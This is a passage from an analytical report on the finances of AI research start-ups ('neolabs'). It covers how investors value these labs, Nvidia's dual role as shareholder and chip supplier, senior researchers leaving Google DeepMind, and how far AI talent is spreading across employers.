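| Return if the company ends at $100 billion | 2.5 times | 87 times |
| Chance of success needed to break even | 40% | 1.2% |

The figures in the last row leave out any money recovered from a failed laboratory and the time investors wait. A return of 2.5 times the stake over ten years is a little under 10% a year, which is poor for the risk of losing everything. If selling a failed team returned 20% of the stake, the expensive laboratory would need a 34% chance of success instead of 40%, an improvement too small to make a bad investment a good one.

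Dilution hardly matters in these two cases, although Leonis uses the example to warn about laboratories that need much more capital. Today's shareholders keep 81% of one company and 87% of the other, so nearly all the difference comes from the price they paid. Dilution would matter much more if the expensive laboratory needed $64 billion, because its shareholders would then keep only half.

The example also assumes that both laboratories end up worth $100 billion. An investor who prefers the expensive one could reply that it is much more likely to get there, but it would have to be about 34 times as likely for the two bets to be equally good. A better reply is that a company that builds superintelligence could be worth much more than $100 billion. If it reached OpenAI's valuation of $1.25 trillion, today's investors would make about 32 times their money. To make ten times their money, they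 need it to reach nearly $400 billion.

Investors may lose money even if they forecast the technology correctly. Leonis notes that railways transformed economies but repeatedly ruined their investors, and that many of the companies that laid the internet's cables went bankrupt. It therefore sorts neolabs by how much their research costs and how quickly successful research would lead to sales, and suggests a suitable kind of investor for each group.

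| Research | Route to sales | Neolabs | Share of capital | Examples | Suitable investors, according to Leonis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| costly | slow | 60 | 60% | superintelligence, humanoid robots, world models | governments, very rich individuals |
| costly | fast | 24 | 30% | frontier models, defence systems | chipmakers, cloud companies, defence contractors |
| cheap | fast | 26 | 8% | small models, formal reasoning | venture funds |
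| cheap | slow | 9 | 2% | AI for science, safety research | universities, charities |

Leonis expects governments and large corporations to take over the deals that don't suit venture funds, and does not expect neolabs to collapse together. A government may reasonably pay more than a fund would for a laboratory that gives the country a strategic capability, even if the shares never do well.

Joshi and colleagues at NEA also want venture money to go elsewhere, but they divide the field by subject. They estimate that AI research laboratories are worth a combined $1.68 trillion, and say 93.6% of that belongs to companies building general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence account for nearly all of that share. They argue that free, downloadable models keep catching up with the expensive ones, so a general-purpose model gives its owner only a brief advantage.

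The sceptics prefer laboratories that specialise in a field such as chemistry or medicine. Such a laboratory would train its model on data that few others have and in a simulation of the work, then check the results against reality, for instance by measuring whether a molecule binds to its target. The checks matter most, because reinforcement learning is only as good as its rewards. This is a plausible way to find a business that a large lab won't quickly copy. It offers less to investors who hope for another OpenAI, and much less to founders like Silver and LeCun, who want general methods.

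### No revenue and no shared milestones

Only 16 of Leonis's 119 neolabs disclose any revenue. Some of the other 103 may have sales they keep private, but Leonis believes most have yet to sell anything. Disclosed revenue doesn't explain the valuations very well. Mistral and Skild, which develops software for robots, are both valued at $14 billion. That is 35 times Mistral's revenue of about $400 million a year, and more than 460 times the $30 million Skild has reported.

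Investors can fairly answer that they never expected early revenue. Joshi and colleagues say a neolab's backers must be ready to wait five to seven years for a commercial signal, and most of these companies are under three years old. But during that wait, investors cannot tell from a laboratory's accounts whether it will succeed.

Biotechnology companies also spend years on research before they sell anything, but their investors have a better way to follow progress. A drug has to pass laboratory tests, then three phases of human trials, then a regulator's review. Each stage tests something defined in advance, such as whether the drug is safe or works better than a placebo. Investors can revalue the company after each result and compare it with others at the same stage.

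Nothing like this exists for neolabs, according to Leonis. Their valuations rise when a famous researcher joins, a chipmaker promises computing capacity, or the company shows investors the results of its own private tests. From the first two, investors learn what is going into the research but very little about what is coming out. Private test results are better evidence, but the company chooses which ones to show.

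Neolabs could reduce this difference if they wanted to. A laboratory with a working language model can run it on public benchmarks, and one with a new training method can publish a paper and let others repeat the experiment, as LeCun and his colleagues did with LeWorldModel. These tests are less decisive than a drug trial, and they suit chatbots better than world models or self-improving systems, but a laboratory that publishes nothing for two years has still chosen to be hard to judge.

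Biotechnology also gives investors some encouragement. Etzioni writes that fewer than one in ten drugs that enter laboratory testing reach the market, and that development takes about a decade and $1 billion. But he cites a Bentley University study of 319 biotechnology companies that went public between 1997 and 2016. More than half failed, but the group as a whole created over $100 billion of value for shareholders. All 319 had already survived long enough to go public, so a group of seed-stage companies would probably do worse.

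Etzioni's other comparisons are less useful. He lists Magic Leap, which raised $3.5 billion for a headset that flopped, and the video service Quibi, which raised $1.75 billion and lasted six months. Both had famous founders and no product when they raised much of their money. Few people doubt that investors can overpay for a reputation, which is all these examples show. He picked them because they failed, and neither was a research laboratory.

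### Whether the money arrives at once

A laboratory may not receive the full announced sum at once. Biotechnology investors often pay in stages, releasing each payment when the company reaches an agreed scientific result. The Financial Times's Lex column has pointed out that neolab investors may also pay in stages. Etzioni says they instead provide the money in one large round based on a CV, and considers this the most dangerous difference between neolabs and biotechnology.

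Investors risk much less if they pay in stages. If they announce $1 billion but pay $250 million now and the rest only after certain results, they lose only $250 million if the laboratory fails quickly. The laboratory also has far less money to spend than press reports suggest. Neolabs rarely publish their contracts, so Lex and Etzioni could both be right about different deals.

Investors can still pay in stages without shared milestones. An investor and a laboratory can agree on their own target, such as a score on a particular test or a model of a certain size. It is harder to choose a target that measures progress without forcing the researchers back into the short-term work they left a large lab to escape.

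Paying in stages would also give investors some influence they otherwise lack. Mira Murati has a vote on Thinking Machines' board equal to all the other votes plus one, according to Future Nexus, a newsletter. It quoted the Financial Times writer Robin Wigglesworth, who was alarmed that investors would give $2 billion to a founder with no disclosed product or strategy "and bake in zero control". Once investors have handed over all the money, they can do little if they lose faith in such a founder except refuse to invest again.

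### Thinking Machines' unfinished round

In late 2025 Thinking Machines tried to raise money at a valuation of $50 billion, about four times the $12 billion of its first round, but did not close the deal. Leonis argues that the company had made far too little public progress to explain the increase, so the price mostly reflected investors' mood.

Etzioni repeats a story from the journalist Derek Thompson that supports this view. One investor called an earlier meeting with Murati's company "the most absurd pitch meeting" because she could not answer questions about what it was building. The investor is anonymous and other firms at the time evidently came away impressed, so the story is better evidence that investors knew little than that the company had no plan.

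Enough investors refused the $50 billion valuation for the deal to collapse, which can also count in the market's favour because it shows that a famous founder cannot simply name a price. But the valuation did not fall back to $12 billion. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* later reported talks to raise at least $1 billion at a pre-investment valuation of $40 billion or more, with the venture firm Accel expected to lead.

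By September 2026 the amount under discussion for Thinking Machines Lab had grown to between $5 billion and $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia, according to *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026). In November the Russian business site RB.RU reported that the company was preparing to raise $5 billion at a $40 billion valuation, although a third of its team had left, some of them for Meta (Стаценко, 2026, *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, "Start-up of former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati prepares to raise $5 billion").

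Those departures count against the theory that investors are buying a team. If investors were paying mostly for the people at a $12 billion valuation, losing a third of them should have lowered the price. Perhaps the company's progress on its product and research outweighed the loss, or the people who left were easy to replace. Nvidia's large share of the proposed round suggests another explanation, because Nvidia has more to gain from investing than a rise in the company's share price.

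### Nvidia as shareholder and supplier

Nvidia owns shares in 34 of Leonis's 119 neolabs, more than any venture firm does. It invests more often in the most expensive ones and has backed nine of Etzioni's 12. Other chipmakers also invest, on a smaller scale. Huxiu found AMD among the investors in three of its nine young companies, and Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm all backed Hark, which is developing a personal AI device. The four compete, but they all want AI to run on devices that Apple and Google don't control.

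Nobody publishes how much of Nvidia's investment comes back as chip purchases. If compute takes 60% of a neolab's spending, in line with Radical's estimate, and half of that reaches Nvidia, the company would receive roughly 30 cents of every dollar the laboratory spends. The other half of the compute spending would pay for electricity, buildings, cloud companies' profits and other firms' chips.

Nvidia reportedly put at least $250 million into Ineffable Intelligence's $1.1 billion round. On these assumptions, Nvidia would eventually sell the company about $330 million of chips, more than it invested, because the company would also spend other shareholders' money on chips. If Nvidia supplied half of a $6 billion round for Thinking Machines, it would invest $3 billion and get back about $1.8 billion in sales.

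The arrangement is less circular than it looks from these totals. Ineffable would presumably have bought many of the same chips with another investor's money. Nvidia's investment creates only the sales that its own dollars pay for, about 30 cents for each dollar, and part of that covers the cost of making the chips. Nvidia therefore cannot recover its investment through chip sales alone and also needs its shares in Ineffable to have value.

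Nvidia may also get an early view of ambitious research and commitments to use its chips, according to Etzioni. A laboratory that builds its software around those chips is less likely to switch to Google's or AMD's. These benefits can make a high price worthwhile for Nvidia. But it is also taking a concentrated risk, because if funding for neolabs dries up, its shares in them will lose value just as their chip orders fall.

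### The interests behind the arguments

Nearly everyone who has published a detailed case about neolab prices also invests in AI companies.

| Investor | What it argues | What it stands to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Radical Ventures | one success can justify many failures | higher prices for its own neolabs, including World Labs and Discovery Loop |
| NEA | specialised laboratories are the better bet | interest in its own, such as CuspAI, which designs materials |
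| Leonis Capital | much of the capital does not suit venture funds | support for the cheaper deals it can afford |
| Nvidia | little in public; it invests widely | chip sales as well as a rise in its shares |

Radical led Discovery Loop's seed round, according to AIAIAI.FYI, so it has a large financial stake in the idea that a famous team is worth paying for early. Its report lists the main dangers, including large labs overtaking the newcomers and sales growing too slowly to justify the purchase price. These warnings deserve more trust than its enthusiasm because they don't help it sell shares. NEA's essay and Radical's report both end with an invitation to founders, and one of NEA's investments, World Labs, is less specialised than the companies NEA recommends.

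Leonis has ties to the companies it writes about. One of its two heads, Jenny Xiao, was an early researcher at OpenAI, and people from Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have invested in its second fund, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Raises New Fund to Back AI Startups* (2025). Leonis has also been too pessimistic about prices before. In March 2025 its newsletter published an analysis subtitled "Why OpenAI Isn't Worth $300B". Investors have since reportedly valued OpenAI at more than four times that. Those investors may be wrong too, but anyone who followed the analysis missed a large paper gain.

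## What the departures cost the large labs and how they respond

Investors reportedly value four former Google researchers and their plans at $10 billion, which makes sense only if the researchers can succeed without Google. Google's leaders insist that the company will manage despite their departure.

In June 2026, just after Noam Shazeer left for OpenAI and John Jumper for Anthropic, Demis Hassabis told the news site Semafor that Google DeepMind had "by far the biggest and broadest research bench" of any lab. A Google spokesperson said that a few departures would not change the company's course.

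Thousands of people contribute to a frontier model by collecting data, designing chips, keeping training runs going when machines fail and turning the model into products. Much of what they have learned is in Google's software or known to colleagues who stay. Someone who leaves can take general knowledge and judgement, but not the code, data or chips. Alphabet plans to spend up to $205 billion on AI this year, about 170 times Discovery Loop's seed round. In their August messages to staff, Pichai and Hassabis pointed to the Gemini app's 950 million monthly users. Hassabis also wrote that no other company has "the full stack", from infrastructure to applications.

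Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over running DeepMind in August, made the same case in a November interview, saying that well-known researchers often change jobs in this field and that their leaving had not affected the work, according to 财联社's *谷歌连发“王炸”模型，逆袭背后秘诀何在？* (2026) ("Google releases one ace model after another: what is behind its comeback?"). He said Google's greatest strength was developing new star researchers. Semafor's reporter went further, arguing that the next breakthrough is more likely to come from ten brilliant graduates than from an executive who made big discoveries years ago.

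Google has sometimes tried hard to keep or win back its leading researchers. In 2024 it reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a licensing deal that brought Shazeer and some of his team back from Character.AI, but he stayed less than two years. Pichai reportedly tried several times to persuade Dean and his colleagues to stay, according to 凤凰网's *只失业了一秒钟！离开谷歌后，“AI教父”创业了* (2026) ("Unemployed for just one second! After leaving Google, the 'godfather of AI' has started a company").

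Other labs' leaders have been just as confident in public. Sam Altman said on a podcast in June 2025 that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted Meta's very large offers. Within two weeks, several senior researchers had accepted, and Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, told staff it felt as if someone had broken into their home.

### What Google's staff figures show

Kahn (2026) remembered in *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* that the lab used to boast that nobody ever left. In June he reported doubts about whether it could stay at the front of the field, because its models no longer topped the leaderboards and its rivals were releasing new models faster.

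The best numbers come from Zeki Data, a British company that uses public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, Meta hired 3 for each one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Anthropic hired 22. DeepMind is therefore still growing. Its ratio would also tend to fall as it grew, even if each person were no more likely to leave, because a larger lab has more people who might leave.

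Zeki also found what it called a net loss of expertise in language models and multimodal systems, which handle images and sound as well as text. Specialists in these areas made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind over 12 months and 15.6% of those who joined. But if two people joined for each one who left, DeepMind gained about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost. Their number would have risen, though their share of the staff may have fallen slightly and the new ones may be less experienced.

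The 2021 paper on AlphaFold2 had 29 authors, 13 of whom have left DeepMind. That is about 11% a year, which is not obviously high for a technology company. The Financial Times reported in July that DeepMind itself had moved most of the authors to other work over the previous year, some of it on Gemini.

Headcounts give every departure equal weight, and Zeki's leaves out managers and executives, so it may not include Dean. Cai's *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* reports that Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer had led Gemini's development together. All three announced their exits within two months. Dean's departure may matter less than that role suggests, because The Information reported talk inside Google that he had become less central to Gemini, though staff still revered him.

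Research suggests that losing a star researcher has a real but limited effect on the people left behind. *Superstar Extinction* (2010), by the economists Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, found that after 112 eminent life scientists died unexpectedly, their collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The effect on Google could be smaller because its former researchers can still collaborate with it, or larger because they can also recruit its staff.

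The departures probably did not cause Google's problems in the first half of 2026. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates by early August. One DeepMind engineer traced the delay to the summer of 2025, when Google concentrated on protecting its search business and beating OpenAI at chat while its rivals worked on coding. Frustration at being behind then became one reason people left.

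### Alphabet's share price

Alphabet's shares fell more than 5% during trading on 5 August, the day Dean's exit became public, and closed 4.03% lower. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) put the loss in market value at about $180 billion. The shares fell more than 1% the next day, according to the share-trading platform Longport.

The news about Dean and his colleagues broke that afternoon, minutes after the announcement of Hassabis's new role. Investors already knew that Gemini 3.5 Pro was late, but the two announcements may have made them take the delay more seriously. No one can tell from the closing price how much of the fall each piece of news caused.

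Economists usually begin by subtracting the part of a fall that the wider market explains:

$$\text{unexplained return} = R - \beta R_m$$

Here $R$ is the share's return that day, $R_m$ is the market's return, and $\beta$ is how strongly the share normally moves with the market. If the market had fallen 1% on 5 August and $\beta$ were 1.2, the unexplained fall would be about 2.8% instead of 4%. That 2.8% would still include the effects of both Dean's exit and Hassabis's new job.

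The size of the fall is another reason to doubt that investors were pricing the four researchers' work. The $180 billion drop was 18 times the reported $10 billion valuation of the company they were founding. They may well be worth more inside Google, with its chips and billions of users, but hardly 18 times more. Investors more likely took the news as a bad sign because people who knew Google's plans had chosen to leave. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management told Cai that the loss would "leave a mark for some time", while Barton Crockett of Rosenblatt called the sell-off "a bit of a nervous reaction", according to Kavout's *Alphabet's 4% Drop Masks AI Momentum Amidst Strategic Leadership Shift*.

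Alphabet's shares had fallen further in June, closing about 5% down on the first Monday after the Shazeer and Jumper announcements. That was a loss of about $264 billion and the steepest one-day fall since May 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Loses Top AI Talent to Rivals*. Alphabet did worse than other large technology companies that day, so the wider market probably does not explain the whole fall. But in October Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion in a day over fears about its AI spending, with no famous researcher leaving, so a one-day price change is weak evidence of what a departure costs.

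### Gemini 4 after the departures

Google's results improved soon after Dean left. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and made it generally available on 13 October. By 18 November it had released four Gemini 4 models, as The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported.

Some forecasters had been much too pessimistic about Gemini. In August, FutureSearch (2026) expected Gemini 4 around June 2027, but Argon arrived five months before the early end of the forecast range. An article by SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, had put Gemini's chance of returning to the front at zero. According to 财联社, DeepMind researchers pinned the article up at their desks and demanded a retraction in November, when DeepMind was back at the top of AI leaderboards.

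Argon itself was less impressive than the speed of its release. It entered the Artificial Analysis index in ninth place, and FutureSearch counts only models in the top five as frontier models. Bloomberg reported that some Google employees said Argon did well on benchmarks but disappointed in real use, particularly on some coding tasks (cited in Oreskovic, 2026, *Google's journey back to the AI frontier*). Google disputed the criticism of the model's coding.

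Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's AI research from end to end. Argon still scored above the trend on Google's internal capabilities index, a result Google credited to more compute and organisational investment, according to the news site Decrypt. This is the best support for the large labs' case, because it attributes a better model to things that don't leave with a researcher. But the explanation is Google's own, and Kavukcuoglu gave a different one six weeks later, when he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent progress.

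The dates also make Gemini 4 a poor test of whether Google misses the people who left.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| late April to late May | Google makes the decisive bets behind its new models, by Kavukcuoglu's account |
| June | Shazeer announces his move to OpenAI |
| late July | Google begins pretraining Gemini 4 |
| 5 August | Dean, Ghemawat, Vinyals and Le announce their departure |
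| 30 September | Google announces Gemini 4 Argon |
| 13 October | Argon becomes generally available |

Kavukcuoglu said in late November that the lab had seen six or seven months earlier what it needed to invest in. Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer were all still at Google at that earlier time. Pretraining also began before Dean announced his exit, and a lab has settled most of a model's design and data by the time pretraining starts. Gemini 4 is therefore partly the work of the researchers who left, and its success is as much evidence of their value as of Google's ability to manage without them.

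Google has lost the work they would have done next. Dean's best-known contributions were systems such as MapReduce, which other engineers built on for years, and nobody can see the effect of a system he never designs. The models that Google plans and trains entirely without him will be better evidence of the loss, especially if they fall behind those of rivals with similar computing power. In October, FutureSearch forecast that a Gemini model would first lead the Artificial Analysis index around November 2027.

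### Investing in the people who leave

Google has kept ties to Discovery Loop by investing in the company and supplying its computing, and the two will work together on a research framework for machine learning systems, Pichai wrote. Google would therefore share in any success and might see some results early.

The money involved is small for Google. If Discovery Loop spent 60% of its $1.2 billion on compute, all from Google, Google Cloud would take in $720 million over several years. Google has not disclosed the size of its stake, but even 10% of a $10 billion company would be worth $1 billion, less than 1% of the market value Alphabet lost on 5 August. The arrangement makes more sense as a cheap way for Google to stay close to four valuable people than as compensation for losing them.

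Renting chips to neolabs also leaves fewer for Google's own researchers, which may add to the frustration that makes them leave. According to SemiAnalysis, Gemini's developers and Google Cloud had fought "desperately" over chips, and the cloud business had won.

Dean told The New York Times that working outside a public company would let the team make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). As an employer, Google could not offer him the freedom he wanted, and once he had decided to leave, investing was probably its best remaining option.

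### Retention pay

A DeepMind engineer told Fortune that Google had given some staff large retention and equity bonuses. Google had also raised pay earlier, when Meta was making aggressive offers. The Verge reported that OpenAI, too, promised special bonuses to about 1,000 researchers and engineers in August 2025, some worth millions of dollars.

Companies usually pay such awards over several years, so that leaving is expensive. For example, a researcher who is awarded $40 million in shares, paid in four equal yearly parts, gives up $30 million by leaving after one year. A rich rival can replace that money, and a neolab can offer shares with the same value on paper.

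Alphabet's shares have little appeal for anyone hoping to become extremely rich. The company is already worth more than $4 trillion, so a tenfold rise would take it above $40 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic could offer shares before going public, and a founder's shares can rise even further.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in July 2025 that the company would not match Meta's offers to individuals because doing so would be unfair to colleagues doing equally good work. Anthropic still had by far the highest ratio of hires to departures in Zeki's data for that year. The rapid rise in the value of its shares must have helped, so its record does not show that a lab can keep people without paying them well.

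Money does little to keep researchers who are exhausted or want to choose their own projects. The DeepMind engineer who described regular 60-hour weeks told Fortune that people under constant pressure burn out.

### Reorganisation

Pichai put Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app under Kavukcuoglu, who reports to him. Kavukcuoglu is also Google's chief AI architect, which gives him influence over how the company divides its chips between research and products. Cai reported that senior people at Google Cloud welcomed the change because they expected a more commercial Gemini.

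Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune that the change moved power from London to Google's headquarters in California. Google denied this and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research freedom. Gemini 4's pretraining began before Pichai announced the new structure, so the change cannot explain much of the model's success.

A more tightly managed organisation may release better products and still lose more scientists. DeepMind had already moved AlphaFold researchers to other projects and, in 2025, made it harder for staff to publish by introducing a six-month delay for some sensitive papers. A former engineer told Fortune that people who joined before 2023 expected a research lab and then had to build products. Google may reasonably decide that a competitive Gemini is worth some departures, but some of its losses would then result from its own choice.

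### Non-compete and notice terms

A non-compete clause bars a former employee from joining or starting a competitor for a set time. Its value to a lab depends heavily on where the employee works.

California has refused to enforce nearly all noncompete clauses since 1872. Its Supreme Court confirmed in 2008, in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen*, that even a narrow restriction on an employee is void. Since 2024, state law has also barred employers from trying to enforce these clauses, wherever the employee signed them. The main exception is for people who sell a business.

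English courts will enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets, and is no wider or longer than necessary. In *Tillman v Egon Zehnder* (2019), the UK Supreme Court removed a few excessive words from a six-month non-compete and upheld the rest. British employers can also put departing employees on garden leave, paying their full salary during the notice period while they stay at home and cannot work for anyone else.

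| Term | California | England |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on competing after leaving | void, except when someone sells a business | valid if reasonable, commonly for three to twelve months |
| Notice | usually none; employees can resign at once | set by contract, often several months for senior staff |
| Ban on recruiting former colleagues | generally void | valid for a limited time if reasonable |
| Theft of trade secrets | employer can sue | employer can sue |

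Dean's departure shows what California's rules allow. He announced Discovery Loop on the day his exit became public, with three Google colleagues as co-founders. Google could still sue if he took secret files, but such a suit would not stop him from using his skills. Google's sister company Waymo sued Uber over files that a departing engineer had downloaded, and Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million.

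DeepMind has more power over its London staff. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that it had used non-competes of six months for some people working on Gemini and a year for some senior researchers. Google said it used them selectively. David Silver may have joined the board of Ineffable Intelligence late because he was waiting for his notice period to end, but neither side has said so.

A year is a long time in a field where Google released four models in five weeks, and what a researcher knows about Google's plans soon goes out of date. The delay therefore protects Google, but it also makes the contract less attractive to sign. Nando de Freitas, who left DeepMind and now works for Microsoft, publicly urged DeepMind's staff not to accept such terms, though he had an interest in giving this advice because he recruits for a competitor. The British government may weaken noncompete clauses.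 In November 2025 it published options for reform that included limiting their length and banning them completely.

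## Is AI talent spreading out or only changing hands?

Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, which already had thousands of staff, in June 2026. Jeff Dean left in August and founded a new laboratory. Both had been leaders of Gemini, but only Dean's departure gave researchers another place to work.

AI talent is spreading out if more employers can lead research near the frontier and no small group of them employs most of the people who know how to do so. Many new companies alone wouldn't show this, because 40 laboratories with a dozen researchers each would leave nearly everyone else where they were. The answer also depends on whether one counts founders, all researchers or money. Founders are clearly spreading out, but most other researchers who leave a large lab seem to join another large one, and money is still concentrated in a few companies.

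Economists have a simple way to measure this. They square each employer's share of the people, add up the squares and divide one by the total, which gives an effective number of employers:

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

Here $s_i$ is the share of leading researchers who work for employer $i$. Suppose four large labs each have a quarter of them, so $N$ is 4. Then a tenth of the researchers at each lab leave and spread evenly across 40 neolabs. There are now 44 employers, but $N$ rises only to 4.9, because the four large labs still have 90% of the people. If instead a tenth of the researchers at three of the labs move to the fourth, which newspapers could also describe as an exodus, $N$ falls to 3.9.

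### Where the founders come from

Radical Ventures counts more than 40 neolab founders who came from DeepMind, more than from the other three frontier labs combined. This is a count of people, and many neolabs have several founders. Leonis Capital traced 284 founders at 119 neolabs, or about 2.4 each. At that rate, 40 founders would be enough for about 17 labs.

According to Leonis, many founders in the United States trained at large labs such as Google, OpenAI or Meta, Chinese founders are more likely to come through universities, and DeepMind is a major source of European founders. So the new labs depend on a few older ones to train their founders, at least in the West. If Google and OpenAI stopped hiring promising researchers, there would probably be fewer neolabs a few years later.

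Radical traces the teams that came straight from universities to Stanford, Berkeley, MIT, Oxford, Harvard, Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon. These teams are the clearest case of talent spreading out, since many of their members would otherwise have been obvious recruits for a large lab.

Leonis thinks a "few thousand" people could lead a training run near the frontier. If there are 3,000, its 284 founders would mean that 9.5% have already left to start companies. The share would be 14% if there are 2,000 and 6% if there are 5,000.

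This is only an illustration, because not all of the 284 are among the few thousand. Some work on robots or drugs and have probably never led a large training run. The calculation also leaves out everyone the founders hired. Nobody has published a count of people in both groups, so the true share could be well below 6%.

Dean's slides for investors named 34 founders who had worked at Google, as reported in Leiphone's *Jeff Dean 创业路演 PPT，惊现 34 位创始人，谷歌系人才占领半壁江山* ("Jeff Dean's pitch deck reveals 34 founders, with Google alumni holding half the field"). They include Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Yang Zhilin, who founded the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The list was meant to impress investors, but it also includes an example of how a breakaway laboratory can spread talent out when it is small and gather it in again once it succeeds. Amodei left Google in 2016, spent several years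 at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic, which now hires more of DeepMind's departing researchers than any other company.

### Moves from one large lab to another

Shazeer's career shows that a researcher who leaves a large lab to found a company can end up working for a large lab again. He left Google in 2021, frustrated that it was slow to release a chatbot he had helped to build, and co-founded Character.AI. Google brought him back in 2024. On 18 June 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI, as Neowin's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* (2026) reported. He called the decision difficult and did not give a reason in the statement quoted in RTTNews' *Gemini AI Project Co-Lead Noam Shazeer Leaves Google To Join OpenAI*.

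John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis for AlphaFold, announced within days that he was leaving for Anthropic. In *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts*, Kahn (2026), who had interviewed Jumper many times, doubted that money was his motive and thought he would only have left for a better scientific opportunity. Anthropic wants to do more in biology, and two of Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him there. Although their moves did not create a new employer, they may well have given Anthropic the people to lead a kind of research it had barely done before, which is also a narrow form of spreading out.

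Zeki Data tracked the moves of ordinary researchers and engineers, which may differ from those of famous ones. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% joined Anthropic, 21% joined Meta and 14% joined OpenAI, Nolan reported. These three large labs took 60% in total. The other 40% went to all other employers, including Microsoft, universities and companies outside frontier AI, so neolabs must have taken less than that, and probably much less.

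Zeki's data is the best evidence that talent is mostly changing hands, but it covers only one lab and omits managers and executives, who are more likely than most to start a company. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, also told Nolan that far more people than usual were leaving DeepMind to start their own companies and taking friends with them.

Moves between large labs can still weaken the biggest employer. By Zeki's count, DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but only 18.6% in 2025–26. In the formula above, a 49% share adds 0.24 to the sum of squares and an 18.6% share adds 0.03. Unless some other company became nearly as dominant, hiring in the region is now much less concentrated. Anthropic, a large American lab, and Mistral, a younger French company, gained the most from DeepMind's decline.

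The large labs are also becoming more equal in size. Since 2022, research and engineering staff has grown by about 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic, compared with 27% at DeepMind, which started much larger. Young researchers can now choose between several big employers at the frontier, whereas one used to be much larger than the rest, at least in Europe. Neolabs had little to do with this change.

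Safe Superintelligence, Discovery Loop, River AI and Recursive Superintelligence have raised about $11 billion between them. They still employ only roughly 145 people in total, according to the latest published figures, which is less than 1% of the number of researchers and engineers in Zeki's data.

### From neolabs back to large labs

Thinking Machines Lab lost nine members of its founding group to large labs in its first year or so, including co-founders Andrew Tulloch, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz. By April 2026, five had gone to Meta, three had returned to OpenAI and one had joined xAI, according to The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab* (2026).

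Meta reportedly offered about $1 billion for Mira Murati's company, and she refused. Meta then hired her colleagues one at a time. Tulloch's package was reportedly worth $1.5 billion over six years. If both figures are right, Meta was willing to pay more for one engineer than it had offered for his employer, although the package, unlike the offer for the company, covers years of future work.

*Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) gives pay as one reason neolabs struggle to keep people. Google and Meta sometimes let researchers turn shares into cash within months. In January, OpenAI and Anthropic were both talking about going public in the next year or two, so a neolab's shares looked riskier. A former OpenAI researcher who knew people at Thinking Machines told Kahn and Goldman that the departures were mostly about money.

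The same person suspected that OpenAI also wanted to disrupt Murati's fundraising, because investors dislike seeing founders leave. This is one anonymous opinion, but it fits OpenAI's interests. If true, a large lab can gain from hiring a rival's staff even when it doesn't much need them. Kahn noted that Zoph, Metz and their colleague Sam Schoenholz joined the product side of OpenAI instead of its research division, and that Zoph had left again by late June.

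Safe Superintelligence lost its chief executive, Daniel Gross, in 2025 when he went to Meta to lead its AI products division, according to Reuters' *Sutskever to lead Safe Superintelligence after Meta poaches CEO Gross* (2025). Hu reported in a fuller version of the story that Gross and Nat Friedman, one of the leaders of Meta's new AI group, had run an investment firm together that had backed Safe Superintelligence. Gross's move is a clear case of a founder going to a large lab, but it is weak evidence of where researchers want to work, because he was an executive and investor more than a research scientist, and Sutskever stayed.

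People have also left large companies for smaller ones. Soumith Chintala, who created the widely used AI software PyTorch at Meta, is now chief technology officer of Thinking Machines. Others have moved between smaller companies. Wojciech Czarnecki, for example, was chief technology officer of Fundamental before joining David Silver's laboratory.

None of the researchers leading the neolabs in this report has publicly announced a return to a large lab. The people who have gone back are mostly co-founders and early staff, who own less of the company and have less say over its research. Their departures matter because one famous scientist can't train a frontier model alone. A neolab that keeps its founder but loses its team still counts as an employer, but it may no longer be able to do the research it was founded to do.

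### Inflection, Adept and Character.AI

Before their acquihires in 2024, Inflection and Adept had each raised hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and Character.AI somewhat less than $200 million. In each deal, the buyer hired the start-up's leading people and licensed its technology instead of buying the company. The start-up then used the licence fee to pay its investors. The table gives the terms the press reported at the time.

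| Start-up | Deal in 2024 | Who got the staff | Reported payment | What investors received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | March | Microsoft: Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and most of about 70 employees | about $650 million | slightly more than they had put in |
| Adept | June | Amazon: David Luan, other co-founders and part of the team | about $330 million | roughly their money back |
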